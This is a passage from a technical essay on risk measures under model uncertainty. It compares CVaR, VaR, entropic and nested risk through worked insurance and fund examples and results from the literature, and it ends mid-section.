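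Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the division instead of postulating it. They take the loss each model would expect if the forecast came from the true distribution, and average it over the models. This average is the sum of a bias term, a term for disagreement among the models, and the models' average generalised entropy. A model's generalised entropy is the lowest loss it could expect. Different loss functions yield different measures of uncertainty that earlier papers had proposed separately. The disagreement term plus the average generalised entropy equals the generalised entropy of the mixture, just as the CVaR gap plus the average CVaR equals the CVaR of the predictive. Alamri and colleagues add that whether the disagreement counts as model uncertainty depends on whether one treats the individual models or their mixture as the predictor.

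CVaR is analogous to their decomposition but not a special case of it, because their theorem requires a penalty whose excess cost is a Bregman divergence, and CVaR's cost function does not meet that condition. With the building worth either 40 or 400 million, for example, the CVaR gap is zero but the mutual information is positive, because a total loss would reveal which model was true. Entropy also does not depend on the size of the losses, so the mutual information would still be 0.046 if a total loss cost 400 million under both of the original warehouse models.

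Another of Kotelevskii and Panov's penalties, the zero-one score, is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Its gap is more like the CVaR gap, because disagreement between the models creates a gap only if it would change the best action. The lowest expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of the most likely outcome, and the gap is zero whenever the models agree on which outcome that is. In both warehouse models, the most likely outcome is no payout, so the risk of the predictive and the average risk are both 0.275.

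The true model's risk can be higher or lower than either side of these inequalities. Schweighofer and colleagues cite the same weakness in average entropy, which can be higher or lower than the true model's entropy. If the harsh model is right, the warehouse has a CVaR of 40 million, which is higher than even the predictive's 34 million.

### VaR has no fixed order

The VaR of the predictive can be below or above the average VaR. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true model is one under which the loss is always 100, and otherwise the loss is always 0. Under the predictive, the loss is 100 with probability 0.05, so the VaR at 0.9 is 0. The VaRs under the two models are 100 and 0, and their average is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. Now suppose instead that two models are equally likely. Under one, the loss is 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and under the other it is always 0. Under the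 predictive, the loss is 100 with probability 0.15, so the VaR at 0.9 is 100, while the average VaR is 50.

| | VaR, predictive | VaR, average | CVaR, predictive | CVaR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a certain loss | 0 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Even chance of a 30% hazard | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

For a loss of 100 with probability $p$, VaR at 0.9 is 0 when $p$ is at most 0.1 and 100 when $p$ is larger. This step function is neither convex nor concave in $p$. CVaR at 0.9 instead rises in proportion to $p$, reaches 100 at $p = 0.1$ and then stays flat, so it is concave in $p$.

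The threshold formula also explains the difference between CVaR and VaR, because CVaR is the lowest cost and VaR is the threshold that attains it. The lowest point of an averaged cost curve is at least the average of the individual lowest points, but averaging does not fix where the minimum falls. Acciaio and Svindland's comparison of contracts also fails for VaR. In the example with the 5% chance, the blended contract always loses 5, so its VaR is 5. Adding the spinner's noise turns the sure loss into a 5% chance of losing 100, and VaR falls to 0. Embrechts and colleagues note that a comonotone measure is concave in mixtures exactly when it is coherent, so VaR, which is comonotone but not coherent, had to fail.

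Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that VaR is further from concavity than the coherent exceptions because, unlike them, it cannot be written as a maximum of concave risk measures. Any concave measure that never exceeded VaR and gave zero to a zero loss would have to be 0 for every $p$ up to 0.1. A concave function that starts flat cannot rise later, so the measure could not reach VaR's value of 100 beyond the step.

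The VaR of the predictive exceeds the average VaR exactly when the predictive probability of a loss above the average VaR is greater than $1-\alpha$. For the warehouse, the average VaR at 0.9 is 17.5 million, and the predictive probability of losing more than that is 8%, which is below 10%, so the VaR of the predictive is lower than the average. In the normal example, the average VaR at 0.99 is 9.31, and the predictive probability of a larger loss is about 3.1%, which is above 1%, so the VaR of the predictive is higher. In general, the only guarantee is that the VaR of the predictive lies between the lowest and highest per-model VaRs, which matters when every model has to meet the same limit.

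This irregularity allows VaR to be less sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can raise a risk measure by any amount if the measure is monotone, concave in the distribution, shifts by any constant added to the loss, and scales by any positive factor multiplying the loss. If a third model with posterior probability 0.001 predicted with certainty a loss of 10 billion from the warehouse, and the other two models kept their relative weights, the predictive's CVaR at 0.9 would rise from 34 to about 134 million. The average CVaR would rise from 26.5 to about 36.5 million, while the predictive's VaR at 0.9 would stay at 10 million. Shapiro and Li note that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage of CVaR because it takes account of very large losses. That argument works if the third model describes a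 real catastrophe, but it is much weaker if the 0.001 comes from a carelessly chosen prior.

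## When every model meets a limit and the mixture breaks it

Suppose a fund may hold a contract only if its CVaR at 0.9 is at most 50. The fund considers two models of the contract equally likely. Under the rare-loss model, the contract loses 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Under the frequent-loss model, it loses 50 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing.

| | Rare-loss model | Frequent-loss model | Predictive |
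|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probability of 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Probability of 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |

Under the rare-loss model, the worst tenth of outcomes is made up of a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 5% chance of losing 0, so its mean is 50. Under the frequent-loss model, every outcome in the worst tenth is a loss of 50, so its mean is also 50. The average risk is therefore 50. The nested risk is also 50 for every outer measure that gives a sure amount its own value, including the worst case over models, because the per-model risk is certain to be 50. But the CVaR of the predictive is $(0.025 \times 100 + 0.075 \times 50)/0.1 = 62.5$, which breaks the limit.

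The contract shows that the risk of the predictive can exceed the worst case over models, although for the warehouse it was lower, at 34 million against 40 million. Blending the models raises CVaR above their average risk. Here the models have the same CVaR, so the average is also the worst case, and any rise above it breaks the limit. If the rare-loss model has posterior probability $w$, the CVaR of the predictive is $50 + 25\min(w, 1-w)$. The fund therefore breaks its limit at every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, and by the most at $w = 1/2$.

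### How the models share the tail

Under the predictive, the probability of a loss above zero is exactly 0.1, so the worst tenth consists of the worst 5% of the rare-loss model's scenarios and the worst 15% of the frequent-loss model's. The average risk uses the worst 10% from each model instead. It includes rare-loss scenarios in which the contract loses nothing and leaves out equally probable frequent-loss scenarios in which it loses 50. Each set has probability 0.025 under the predictive, so replacing the first with the second adds $0.025 \times 50/0.1 = 12.5$ to the mean of the tail.

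Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, give a general decomposition of this kind for risks about which information arrives over time. If the information is the identity of the true model, their result for CVaR becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar P) = \max_{z} \int z_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-(1-\alpha)z_\theta}(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta),$$

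where the multipliers $z_\theta$ lie between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$ and have a posterior mean of 1. Each multiplier is a model's share of the tail divided by its posterior probability. The worst $(1-\alpha)z_\theta$ of each model's scenarios together have probability $1-\alpha$, and the integral is their mean loss. As with the warehouse, that mean is highest for the worst $1-\alpha$ of the whole pool. For the contract, the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, so the levels are 0.95 and 0.85. The CVaRs at those levels are 100 and 50, and $\tfrac12(0.5 \times 100) + \tfrac12(1.5 \times 50) = 62.5$.

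The contract also produces the kind of preference reversal that Pflug and Pichler wanted to prevent. A fund that minimises CVaR at 0.9 prefers a sure loss of 55 to the contract, since the contract's CVaR is 62.5. Once the fund learns which model is true, it prefers the contract whichever model that is, since the contract's CVaR is then 50. A broker could charge the fund a small fee to switch to the sure loss and another to switch back.

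Their remedy is to let the level depend on what the fund has learned. The fund would then judge the contract at level 0.95 if it learns that the rare-loss model is true, and at 0.85 if it learns that the frequent-loss model is. An earlier preprint, *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011), describes this as giving up a constant risk profile. Pflug and Pichler acknowledge a drawback, which is that the adjusted measures depend on the problem, so nobody can specify them as a rule beforehand. Another contract would divide the tail differently and need different levels.

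A position can have a CVaR below the limit under every model but above it under the mixture. If its CVaR is above the limit under every model, however, it is also above the limit under the mixture, because CVaR is concave in the distribution. In *Part III* of a set of lecture slides, Pflug therefore describes CVaR as "rejection consistent" but not acceptance consistent. His example, converted to losses, has one model with equally likely losses of 10, −10 and −20, where negative losses are gains, and another with equally likely losses of 1, −1 and −2. CVaR at level 1/3 is the mean of the worst two of the three outcomes, which is zero for both models. In an equal mixture, the worst four of the six outcomes are 10, 1, −1 and −2, with a mean of 2.

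If losses are never negative and every model has a CVaR of at most $c$, the decomposition also bounds the CVaR of the predictive. A model with a multiplier below 1 contributes at most $c$ times its posterior probability, because taking fewer of its scenarios cannot raise their total loss. A model with a multiplier $z$ above 1 contributes at most $zc$ times its probability. Over all permitted multipliers, these contributions sum to at most $(1+\alpha)c$, which is 95 when the limit is 50 and the level is 0.9. The predictive can come close to this bound. For example, suppose one model has posterior probability 0.9 and loses 5,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while another has posterior probability 0.1 and always loses 50. Each model has a CVaR of 50, and the predictive has a CVaR of 94.55. The bound can fail if some losses are negative. In Pflug's example, both models have a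 CVaR of zero but the mixture's is positive.

### Which risk measures keep the limit

The property that CVaR lacks is

$$\rho(P_\theta) \le c \ \text{ for every } \theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho(\bar P) \le c.$$

Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2014), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, include the two-model version in their definition of a risk measure and call it quasi-convexity. In their interpretation, if two lotteries are acceptable at some level, then a compound lottery that picks one of them at random is acceptable at the same level.

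Many common measures have the property for the same reason. Utility-based shortfall risk is the smallest amount of capital $m$ that makes the remaining loss tolerable on average:

$$\rho(P) = \inf\{m : E_P[g(X-m)] \le z\},$$

where the increasing function $g$ expresses how bad each uncovered loss is and $z$ is the tolerance. For the choices of $g$ below, the risk is at most $c$ exactly when $E_P[g(X-c)] \le z$. The expectation under a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under the models, so if every model passes this test, the mixture does too. The mean, VaR, entropic risk and expectiles are all special cases:

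| Risk measure | $g(y)$ | $z$ | Rare-loss | Frequent-loss | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $y$ | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 1 if $y>0$, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Entropic, $\gamma = 0.01$ | $e^{\gamma y}$ | 1 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Expectile at 0.9 | $0.9y$ if $y>0$, otherwise $0.1y$ | 0 | 32.1 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Quadratic shortfall | $y^2$ if $y>0$, otherwise 0 | 100 | 55.3 | 24.2 | 39.5 |

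CVaR involves a similar test, but the threshold can be chosen freely. By the threshold formula, CVaR is at most $c$ when some threshold $t$ satisfies $t + E[(X-t)^+]/(1-\alpha) \le c$. If all the models pass at the same threshold, so does the mixture. Here, however, the rare-loss model passes only at a threshold of 0, and the frequent-loss model only at 50. Under the predictive, the left-hand side is 62.5 at every threshold from 0 to 50, which is above the limit.

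Variance fails for a similar reason. It is the expected squared distance from whichever centre makes that distance smallest. A sure loss of 0 and a sure loss of 100 both have a variance of zero, but an equal mixture of them has a variance of 2,500. In the contract example, the mixture's variance (398) lies between those of the two models (475 and 319), but passing in one case doesn't establish that the property holds in general.

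A measure can keep the limit and still be imprudent. The VaR of the predictive is 0 in the table, although the fund has a 10% chance of losing at least 50. Acciaio and Svindland prove that if a measure has the limit property and adding noise to a loss never lowers the measure, then holding part of each of two positions is never riskier than holding the riskier one alone. VaR has the limit property but fails this diversification test, so adding noise must sometimes lower it. Acciaio and Svindland conclude that for some pairs of positions, every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers one but VaR is lower for the other.

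Frittelli and colleagues try to make VaR more sensitive to large losses without losing the limit property. They replace its single tolerated probability with one that decreases with the size of the loss. Suppose the tolerated probability is 10% for losses below 80 and 3% for losses of 80 or more. The risk is then the lowest $c$ such that, for every amount $\ell$ above $c$, the probability of losing at least $\ell$ is within the tolerance for $\ell$. If every model meets this condition for a given $c$, so does any mixture of them. For the contract, though, the risk is 100 under the rare-loss model, 50 under the frequent-loss model and 0 under the predictive, because mixing halves the probability of each loss and brings both within tolerance. A fund with a limit of 40 would reject the contract under either model but accept it under the predictive.

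### Equal risks, forecasts and betweenness

A stricter requirement is that the risk measure have convex level sets, meaning that mixing models that all have risk $r$ gives a mixture with risk exactly $r$. CVaR fails this requirement, since mixing two models with a CVaR of 50 can give a mixture with a CVaR of 62.5. If a measure is concave in the distribution, the mixture's risk cannot fall below $r$, so the limit property is enough to give convex level sets.

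The same condition matters for testing forecasts. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a penalty, computed from the forecast and the loss that later occurs, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean, so a bank can rank competing forecasts of the mean by their average squared errors.

Elicitable measures must have convex level sets, a result that Embrechts and colleagues trace to Osband (1985). If a penalty elicits a measure and 50 is the correct forecast under both models, then 50 has a lower expected penalty than any other forecast under each model, and therefore under any mixture of them. So if CVaR at 0.9 were elicitable, the CVaR of the contract's predictive would be 50. It is 62.5, so no penalty can elicit CVaR on its own.

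Embrechts and colleagues show that VaR and CVaR are elicitable together, using a penalty that scores both forecasts at once. By the same argument, if all the models have the same VaR and the same CVaR, so does the mixture. This matches the earlier finding that the average CVaR equals the CVaR of the predictive when the models share a quantile. The mixture can break the limit in the contract example because the two models have different VaRs, 0 and 50.

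Weber (2006) studied risk measures as functions of distributions and distinguished convexity in the distribution from diversification. Ziegel (2016) found that expectiles are the only coherent measures that are elicitable. Bellini and Bignozzi (2015) and Delbaen and co-authors (2016) studied convex measures, where the elicitable ones are, under technical conditions, the shortfall family.

Decision theorists had reached a similar idea from preferences over lotteries. The betweenness axiom, associated with Chew (1983) and Dekel (1986), requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. It relaxes the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which is preferred. Under betweenness, someone who is indifferent between two lotteries finds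 a coin toss between them just as good as either. For a risk measure, betweenness means that the mixture's risk lies between the lowest and highest per-model risks. This implies convex level sets, and Embrechts and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent under a mild assumption.

A fund that uses CVaR violates betweenness, because it would accept the contract under either model but reject a coin toss between them. A defender of betweenness would object that the fund knows it will find the contract acceptable however the coin lands. A defender of CVaR would answer that how much a loss matters depends on how it ranks among all possible outcomes. Under the frequent-loss model, a third of the losses of 50 fall outside the worst tenth of outcomes and do not affect the CVaR, whereas in the mixture all of them fall within the worst tenth.

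The choice is hard to avoid. Embrechts and colleagues consider risk measures that are monotone, shift with constants, assign zero to a zero loss and satisfy a weak continuity condition. They prove that, among these, only entropic risk (including the mean as the limiting case $\gamma = 0$) both has convex level sets and is concave in the distribution. The largest possible loss also has both properties but violates the continuity condition.

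In their outline of the proof, the two properties make models of equal risk interchangeable inside any larger mixture, under suitable conditions. A classical theorem then implies that the risk is $u^{-1}(E[u(X)])$ for some increasing function $u$. Because a sure extra loss of 5 must always add 5 to the risk, $u$ must be linear or exponential. Acciaio and Svindland had suggested that concavity is probably a better requirement for distributions than quasi-convexity. They noted that a measure can have both, but this proof shows that very few do.

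### Can a limit be broken if no model breaks it?

One might object that the fund has no reason to worry, because if either of its two models is true, the true CVaR is 50 and the contract meets the limit. Neither model gives 62.5, so on this view that figure reflects only the fund's ignorance of which model is true.

But the fund has to decide without knowing which model is right. Given its evidence, it faces a 2.5% chance of losing 100 and a 7.5% chance of losing 50. If those were the known odds of a lottery, nobody would dispute that the lottery's CVaR is 62.5.

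The two figures of 50 also depend on information that the fund does not have. Each is the cost in the threshold formula when the fund sets aside the best amount for that model:

| Amount set aside | Cost if rare-loss is true | Cost if frequent-loss is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |

No single amount gives a cost of 50 under both models. By setting aside 25, the fund can guarantee a cost of at most 62.5 under either model. It cannot guarantee less, because the average of the two costs is at least 62.5 whatever amount it sets aside. So the reply doesn't depend on trusting the posterior. Even a fund that ignored the models' weights and wanted protection against both would have to budget for 62.5 if it set the money aside before learning which model was true.

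The objection is stronger when the limit concerns a long record instead of one decision. Suppose the fund holds 1,000 separate contracts and the same unknown model applies to all of them. Under the rare-loss model, about 50 contracts lose 100 each, and under the frequent-loss model, about 150 lose 50 each. The hundred worst results average about 50 in both cases, so an auditor would find the limit met. If each contract instead had its own model, with about half of each kind, roughly 25 would lose 100 and 75 would lose 50, and the hundred worst would average 62.5. The contract can therefore meet a limit on the frequency of losses under the true model and still break a limit on the risk the fund faces given what it knows.

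### Measures for which the mixture reproduces the worst case

Cuchiero and colleagues instead design risk measures for which the mixture gives the same answer as a worst case. One of their two requirements on how the risk varies with the model is that if one model rules out everything another does, its risk can be no higher. Two models that rule out exactly the same events must therefore have the same risk. They aim to capture every scenario that could happen, without necessarily considering how probable it is, and compare this to pricing options by the absence of arbitrage.

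One of their constructions starts from a risk measure that depends on the loss in every scenario but not on probabilities. Given a model, the analyst may change the loss in any scenario that the model rules out, and reports the lowest risk obtainable this way. A model that rules out more scenarios allows more changes, so the first requirement holds automatically. If the starting measure is the largest loss in any scenario, the contract has a risk of 100 under the rare-loss model and 50 under the frequent-loss model. Its risk under the predictive is 100, the higher of the two.

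Their general theorem takes the worst case over a larger set containing the models and all their countable mixtures. Some mixture in this set rules out exactly the same events as the predictive, so by the second requirement it has the same risk. Every other member of the set rules out at least those events, so its risk is no higher. The worst case over the set therefore equals the risk of the predictive. With a continuous range of parameters, the proof assumes that the probabilities of all events vary continuously and uniformly with the parameter, and the result covers a set of models with total prior probability 1. Stock-price models that differ only in volatility violate this assumption, because each volatility produces a pattern in the price path that the others rule out.

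Including the mixtures in the set is essential. Cuchiero and colleagues show this with an example built from CVaR. In one version, twenty models each spread their probability evenly over a different twentieth of the states, and the position loses 1 in a fifth of the states. The measure is the largest expected loss over distributions that give no set of states more than ten times its probability under a uniform reference distribution. None of these distributions puts all its probability on a single twentieth, so each model has no distribution to maximise over, and its risk is minus infinity by convention. An equal mixture of the twenty models is the uniform distribution, under which the risk is 1.

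That measure agrees with ordinary CVaR only when the model is the reference distribution. Ordinary CVaR caps reweighting relative to the model it is evaluating, so changing the model's probabilities changes the permitted distributions even if the possible events stay the same. In the rare-loss model, raising the probability of a loss of 100 from 0.05 to 0.06 raises CVaR from 50 to 60, although the possible losses are the same. Raising that probability to 0.15 raises VaR at 0.9 from 0 to 100. Both changes violate the second requirement. Cuchiero and colleagues observe that even the expected value, the most basic premium calculation in life insurance, violates this requirement.

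The agreement between the mixture and the worst case therefore has a drawback, because two priors that rule out the same sets of models always give the same risk, whatever weights they put on the rest. For example, if the risk measure is the largest possible loss, the contract has a risk of 100 whether the rare-loss model has a posterior probability of one half or one in a million.

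## Where the nested risk falls relative to the other two

The nested risk can be lower or higher than the risk of the predictive, depending on the risk measures and on how the models differ. For the fund's contract, the nested risk was 50 and the risk of the predictive was 62.5. In the normal example, with CVaR at 0.99 in both layers, the nested risk was higher, at 18.66 compared with 13.33.

### Nested risk and average risk

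Average risk is nested risk with the mean as the outer measure. So if the outer measure never falls below the mean, the nested risk is at least the average risk:

$$\rho_{\text{out}}\big(\rho_{\text{in}}(P_\theta)\big) \;\ge\; \int \rho_{\text{in}}(P_\theta)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The inner measure can be anything, including VaR. CVaR qualifies as an outer measure because the mean of the worst part of a distribution is at least the mean of the whole, and entropic risk qualifies by Jensen's inequality. With an outer CVaR at any level above zero, the nested risk equals the average risk only if the risk is the same under every model, as it is for the fund's contract.

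An outer VaR can be lower than the average risk, because VaR at level $\beta$ doesn't depend on how large the risk is under the worst models if their total posterior probability is at most $1-\beta$. The warehouse has per-model CVaRs of 22 million and 40 million, with an average of 26.5 million. An outer VaR at 0.75 gives 22 million, which is below the average, and an outer VaR at any higher level gives 40 million. Raising the level doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a third model, with posterior probability 0.005, predicts a loss of 10 billion with certainty. The average risk rises to about 76 million, but an outer VaR at 0.99 still gives 40 million. This matters in practice because Ma and colleagues develop algorithms both for an outer VaR with an inner expectation and for CVaR in both layers, and only the version with CVaR is always at least as large as the average.

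### The entropic line

Entropic risk puts all three combinations on a single scale. Let the inner parameter be $\gamma > 0$ and the outer parameter $\lambda > 0$. The per-model risk and the nested risk are

$$r_\theta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log E_\theta\big[e^{\gamma X}\big], \qquad N(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \int e^{\lambda r_\theta}\,\pi(d\theta).$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

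$$N(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \int \Big(E_\theta\big[e^{\gamma X}\big]\Big)^{\lambda/\gamma}\,\pi(d\theta).$$

If $\lambda = \gamma$, the exponent is 1 and the integral is the expectation of $e^{\gamma X}$ under the predictive. The nested risk then equals the risk of the predictive for any models and weights.

For other values of $\lambda$, we need to know that $N$ rises with $\lambda$. Take $\lambda < \mu$. The function $y^{\mu/\lambda}$ is convex for positive $y$, so Jensen's inequality gives

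$$\Big(\int e^{\lambda r_\theta}\,\pi(d\theta)\Big)^{\mu/\lambda} \le \int e^{\mu r_\theta}\,\pi(d\theta).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\mu$ gives $N(\lambda) \le N(\mu)$.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $e^{\lambda r_\theta}$ is close to $1 + \lambda r_\theta$, so $N(\lambda)$ approaches the average risk. Now suppose the model with the largest risk, $r_{\max}$, has posterior probability $p$. That model's term alone makes $N(\lambda)$ at least $r_{\max} + (\log p)/\lambda$, and $N(\lambda)$ can never exceed $r_{\max}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the lower bound approaches $r_{\max}$, so $N(\lambda)$ approaches the worst case over models.

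Here are the results for the warehouse, in millions, with $\gamma = 0.1$:

| Outer parameter $\lambda$ | Nested risk | Equal to |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 15.5 | average risk |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | |
| 0.1 | 17.3 | risk of the predictive |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | |
| 1 | 23.7 | |
| approaching infinity | 25.0 | worst case over models |

The last figure is the harsh model's entropic risk, not the largest possible loss of 40 million. It would reach 40 million only if the insurer also raised the inner parameter.

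Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, show that entropic risk rises with its parameter by a different route, which also explains what the outer parameter does. Applied to the outer layer, their formula is

$$N(\lambda) = \sup_{q}\Big\{\int r_\theta\,q(d\theta) - \frac{1}{\lambda}H(q\,|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ is an alternative set of weights on the models, and the relative entropy $H(q\,|\,\pi) = \int \log(dq/d\pi)\,dq$ measures how far it departs from the posterior. A pessimist may replace the posterior with less favourable weights but incurs a penalty for the departure, and a larger $\lambda$ makes that penalty smaller. An outer CVaR also lets the pessimist change the weights, but it caps each weight instead of penalising the change.

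For normal losses, the nested entropic risk is linear in $\lambda$. A normal loss with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ has entropic risk $m + \gamma s^2/2$. With the earlier standard deviations of 4 for the outcome and 3 for the unknown mean, the average risk is $8\gamma$ and the nested risk is $8\gamma + 4.5\lambda$. When $\lambda = \gamma$, the nested risk is $12.5\gamma$, the entropic risk of a normal loss with variance 25, so it adds the two variances as the predictive does. Nested VaR and CVaR instead add the standard deviations, which is why they were higher than the predictive in this example.

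### When nesting a measure with itself changes nothing

Any other nested risk that always agrees with the risk of the predictive must use the same measure in both layers. Suppose a nested risk always equals some function $f$ of the predictive, and that both layers assign a sure loss a risk equal to that loss. If there is only one model, the nested risk is the inner risk, so $f$ is the inner measure. If each model predicts a sure loss, the nested risk is the outer measure applied to the predictive, so $f$ is also the outer measure.

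The question is therefore which measures $\rho$ satisfy

$$\rho\Big(\sum_i p_i P_i\Big) = \rho\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\delta_{\rho(P_i)}\Big)$$

for every list of models $P_i$ and weights $p_i$, where $\delta_x$ is a sure loss of $x$. In words, replacing each model with a sure loss equal to its risk must leave the overall risk unchanged.

Kupper and Schachermayer answer the question for risks that unfold over time, where the property is called time consistency. They consider risk measures that are monotone, shift with constants, give zero to a zero loss and depend only on the distribution. They also require relevance, which means that any possible loss with no offsetting gain has a positive risk. They prove that the only time-consistent measures meeting these conditions are the entropic family, including the mean at $\gamma = 0$ and the largest possible loss at $\gamma = \infty$. Members with negative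 $\gamma$ reward risk, and only those with $\gamma \ge 0$ are convex.

Relevance excludes the smallest possible loss, which satisfies the equation but would give zero risk to a 99% chance of losing 100.

Their proof starts from a fair coin toss that adds or subtracts a tiny amount. Some entropic measure gives that toss the same risk as $\rho$ does. A random walk made of such tosses, stopped at a suitable time, can approximate any bounded loss. Time consistency means that $\rho$ assigns each toss the same risk, whatever happened before it. So $\rho$ and the entropic measure agree on the whole walk and, in the limit as the tosses shrink, on the loss.

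The original theorem assumes an unlimited number of dates, but model uncertainty has only two stages, one for the model and one for the loss. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two stages are enough. Their proof assumes neither convexity nor continuity, and the displayed equation is one of its steps. The equation has to hold for every list of models, so a measure outside the family can still match the risk of the predictive by coincidence in a particular problem.

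Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, the theorem leaves just the expectation and the maximum, a consequence that Shapiro and Li also state. To see why, note that doubling a loss is equivalent to doubling the parameter and then the result:

$$\rho_\gamma(2X) = 2\,\rho_{2\gamma}(X).$$

Coherence requires $\rho_\gamma(2X) = 2\rho_\gamma(X)$, so $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$ would have to give the same risk. But entropic risk strictly increases with $\gamma$ over finite values whenever the loss can take more than one value, so only $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = \infty$ remain. This excludes CVaR at levels strictly between 0 and 1.

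Many more measures make the nested and predictive figures equal if adding a constant to the payout need not change the measure by the same amount. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that, under continuity conditions, these are the measures of the form $u^{-1}(E[u(X)])$ for an increasing function $u$. Gerber had reached a similar result for insurance premiums, where the premium for a risk must equal the premium for its conditional premium. The root mean square of the payout is one such measure. It is 8.9 million under the mild model and 18.7 million under the harsh one, and the nested and predictive figures are both 12.1 million. But adding a sure 5 million to every payout raises the mild model's figure by only 2.8 million, so this measure cannot serve directly as a capital requirement.

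Beiglböck and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They consider it a strong requirement that risk depend only on the final distribution, because this ignores when the uncertainty is resolved. If risk may also depend on the stages, then time consistency, relevance and a continuity condition lead to general nested risk, where the user chooses the risk measure for each stage. For model uncertainty, their result covers the average risk, whose outer measure is the mean, but it covers the risk of the predictive only in the entropic case.

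### Measures that keep one of the two orders

Even if a measure fails the equality, one of the two risks might never exceed the other. Lacker (2015), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, calls a measure acceptance consistent if the risk of the predictive never exceeds the nested risk with the same measure in both layers, and rejection consistent if that nested risk never exceeds the risk of the predictive. Weber had studied weaker versions of both conditions, which concern only whether a limit is met. CVaR satisfies the weaker version of rejection consistency but neither of Lacker's conditions.

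A loss is acceptable if its risk is at most zero. Lacker proves that a risk measure is acceptance consistent if and only if the sum of two losses is acceptable whenever the first is acceptable and the second is acceptable given any value of the first.

He also finds a sufficient condition for shortfall risks with the test $E[\ell(X-m)] \le 1$, where $\ell$ is convex and increasing and $\ell(0) = 1$. Shortfall risk is acceptance consistent if $\ell(x+y) \le \ell(x)\ell(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. To check this directly, let $r_\theta$ be the per-model risk and $N$ the nested risk. Then

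$$\ell(X-N) \le \ell(X-r_\theta)\,\ell(r_\theta-N).$$

The first factor on the right has an expectation of at most 1 under model $\theta$, because $r_\theta$ is enough capital for that model. The second factor has a posterior average of at most 1, because $N$ is enough capital for the random per-model risk. So $N$ is enough capital under the predictive, and the risk of the predictive is at most $N$.

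The exponential function satisfies the condition with equality and gives entropic risk. Another function that satisfies the condition is $e^{0.1y}$ for shortfalls ($y > 0$) and $e^{0.05y}$ for surpluses ($y \le 0$). With this second function, the warehouse's risk of the predictive is 19.7 million and its nested risk is 21.0 million.

Lacker finds few acceptance or rejection consistent measures beyond entropic risk and modest variations on it. For coherent measures, he derives a requirement he calls very stringent, and the only ones he confirms meet it are the expectation and the maximum. For CVaR, one has to look at how the models differ or accept a bound at another level.

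### CVaR when only the location is uncertain

Suppose that all the models agree on the shape of the loss and differ only in where it lies. The loss is then $m_\theta + Z$, where $m_\theta$ depends on the model and $Z$ has the same distribution under all of them. The normal example has this form. The per-model CVaR is $m_\theta + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$, so the nested risk with outer level $\beta$ is

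$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(m_\theta) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z).$$

The predictive is the distribution of the sum $m_\theta + Z$. By the pooling condition for coherent measures,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar P) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(m_\theta) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z).$$

If $\beta \ge \alpha$, the right-hand side is at most the nested risk, so the nested risk is at least the risk of the predictive. The same proof works for any coherent measure used in both layers. The inequality can fail if $\beta < \alpha$. For example, at $\beta = 0$ the nested risk is the average risk, which is at most the risk of the predictive.

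VaR does not satisfy the pooling condition, and the two loans from the introduction show that its nested risk can be lower than the risk of the predictive. One loan's loss is the unknown location and the other's is $Z$, and each loan has a 6% chance of losing 100. With VaR at level 0.9 in both layers, the nested risk is $0 + 0 = 0$. The predictive has an 11.6% chance of a loss of at least 100, so its VaR is 100.

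For entropic risk with equal parameters, the nested risk equals the risk of the predictive, since the entropic risk of a sum of independent losses is the sum of their entropic risks. A weighted average of entropic risks with different parameters is also additive in this way, so the two risks are still equal when only the location is uncertain. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Goovaerts and co-authors that these weighted averages are the only additive risk measures. But additivity does not guarantee equality when the models differ in shape. For example, if the measure is half the mean plus half the entropic risk with $\gamma = 0.1$, the warehouse's risk of the predictive is 11.2 million, while nesting the measure with itself gives 10.9 million.

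### An upper bound for nested CVaR

Nested CVaR can exceed the CVaR of the predictive at the same level, but it cannot exceed it at a sufficiently high level. For an inner level $\alpha$ and an outer level $\beta$,

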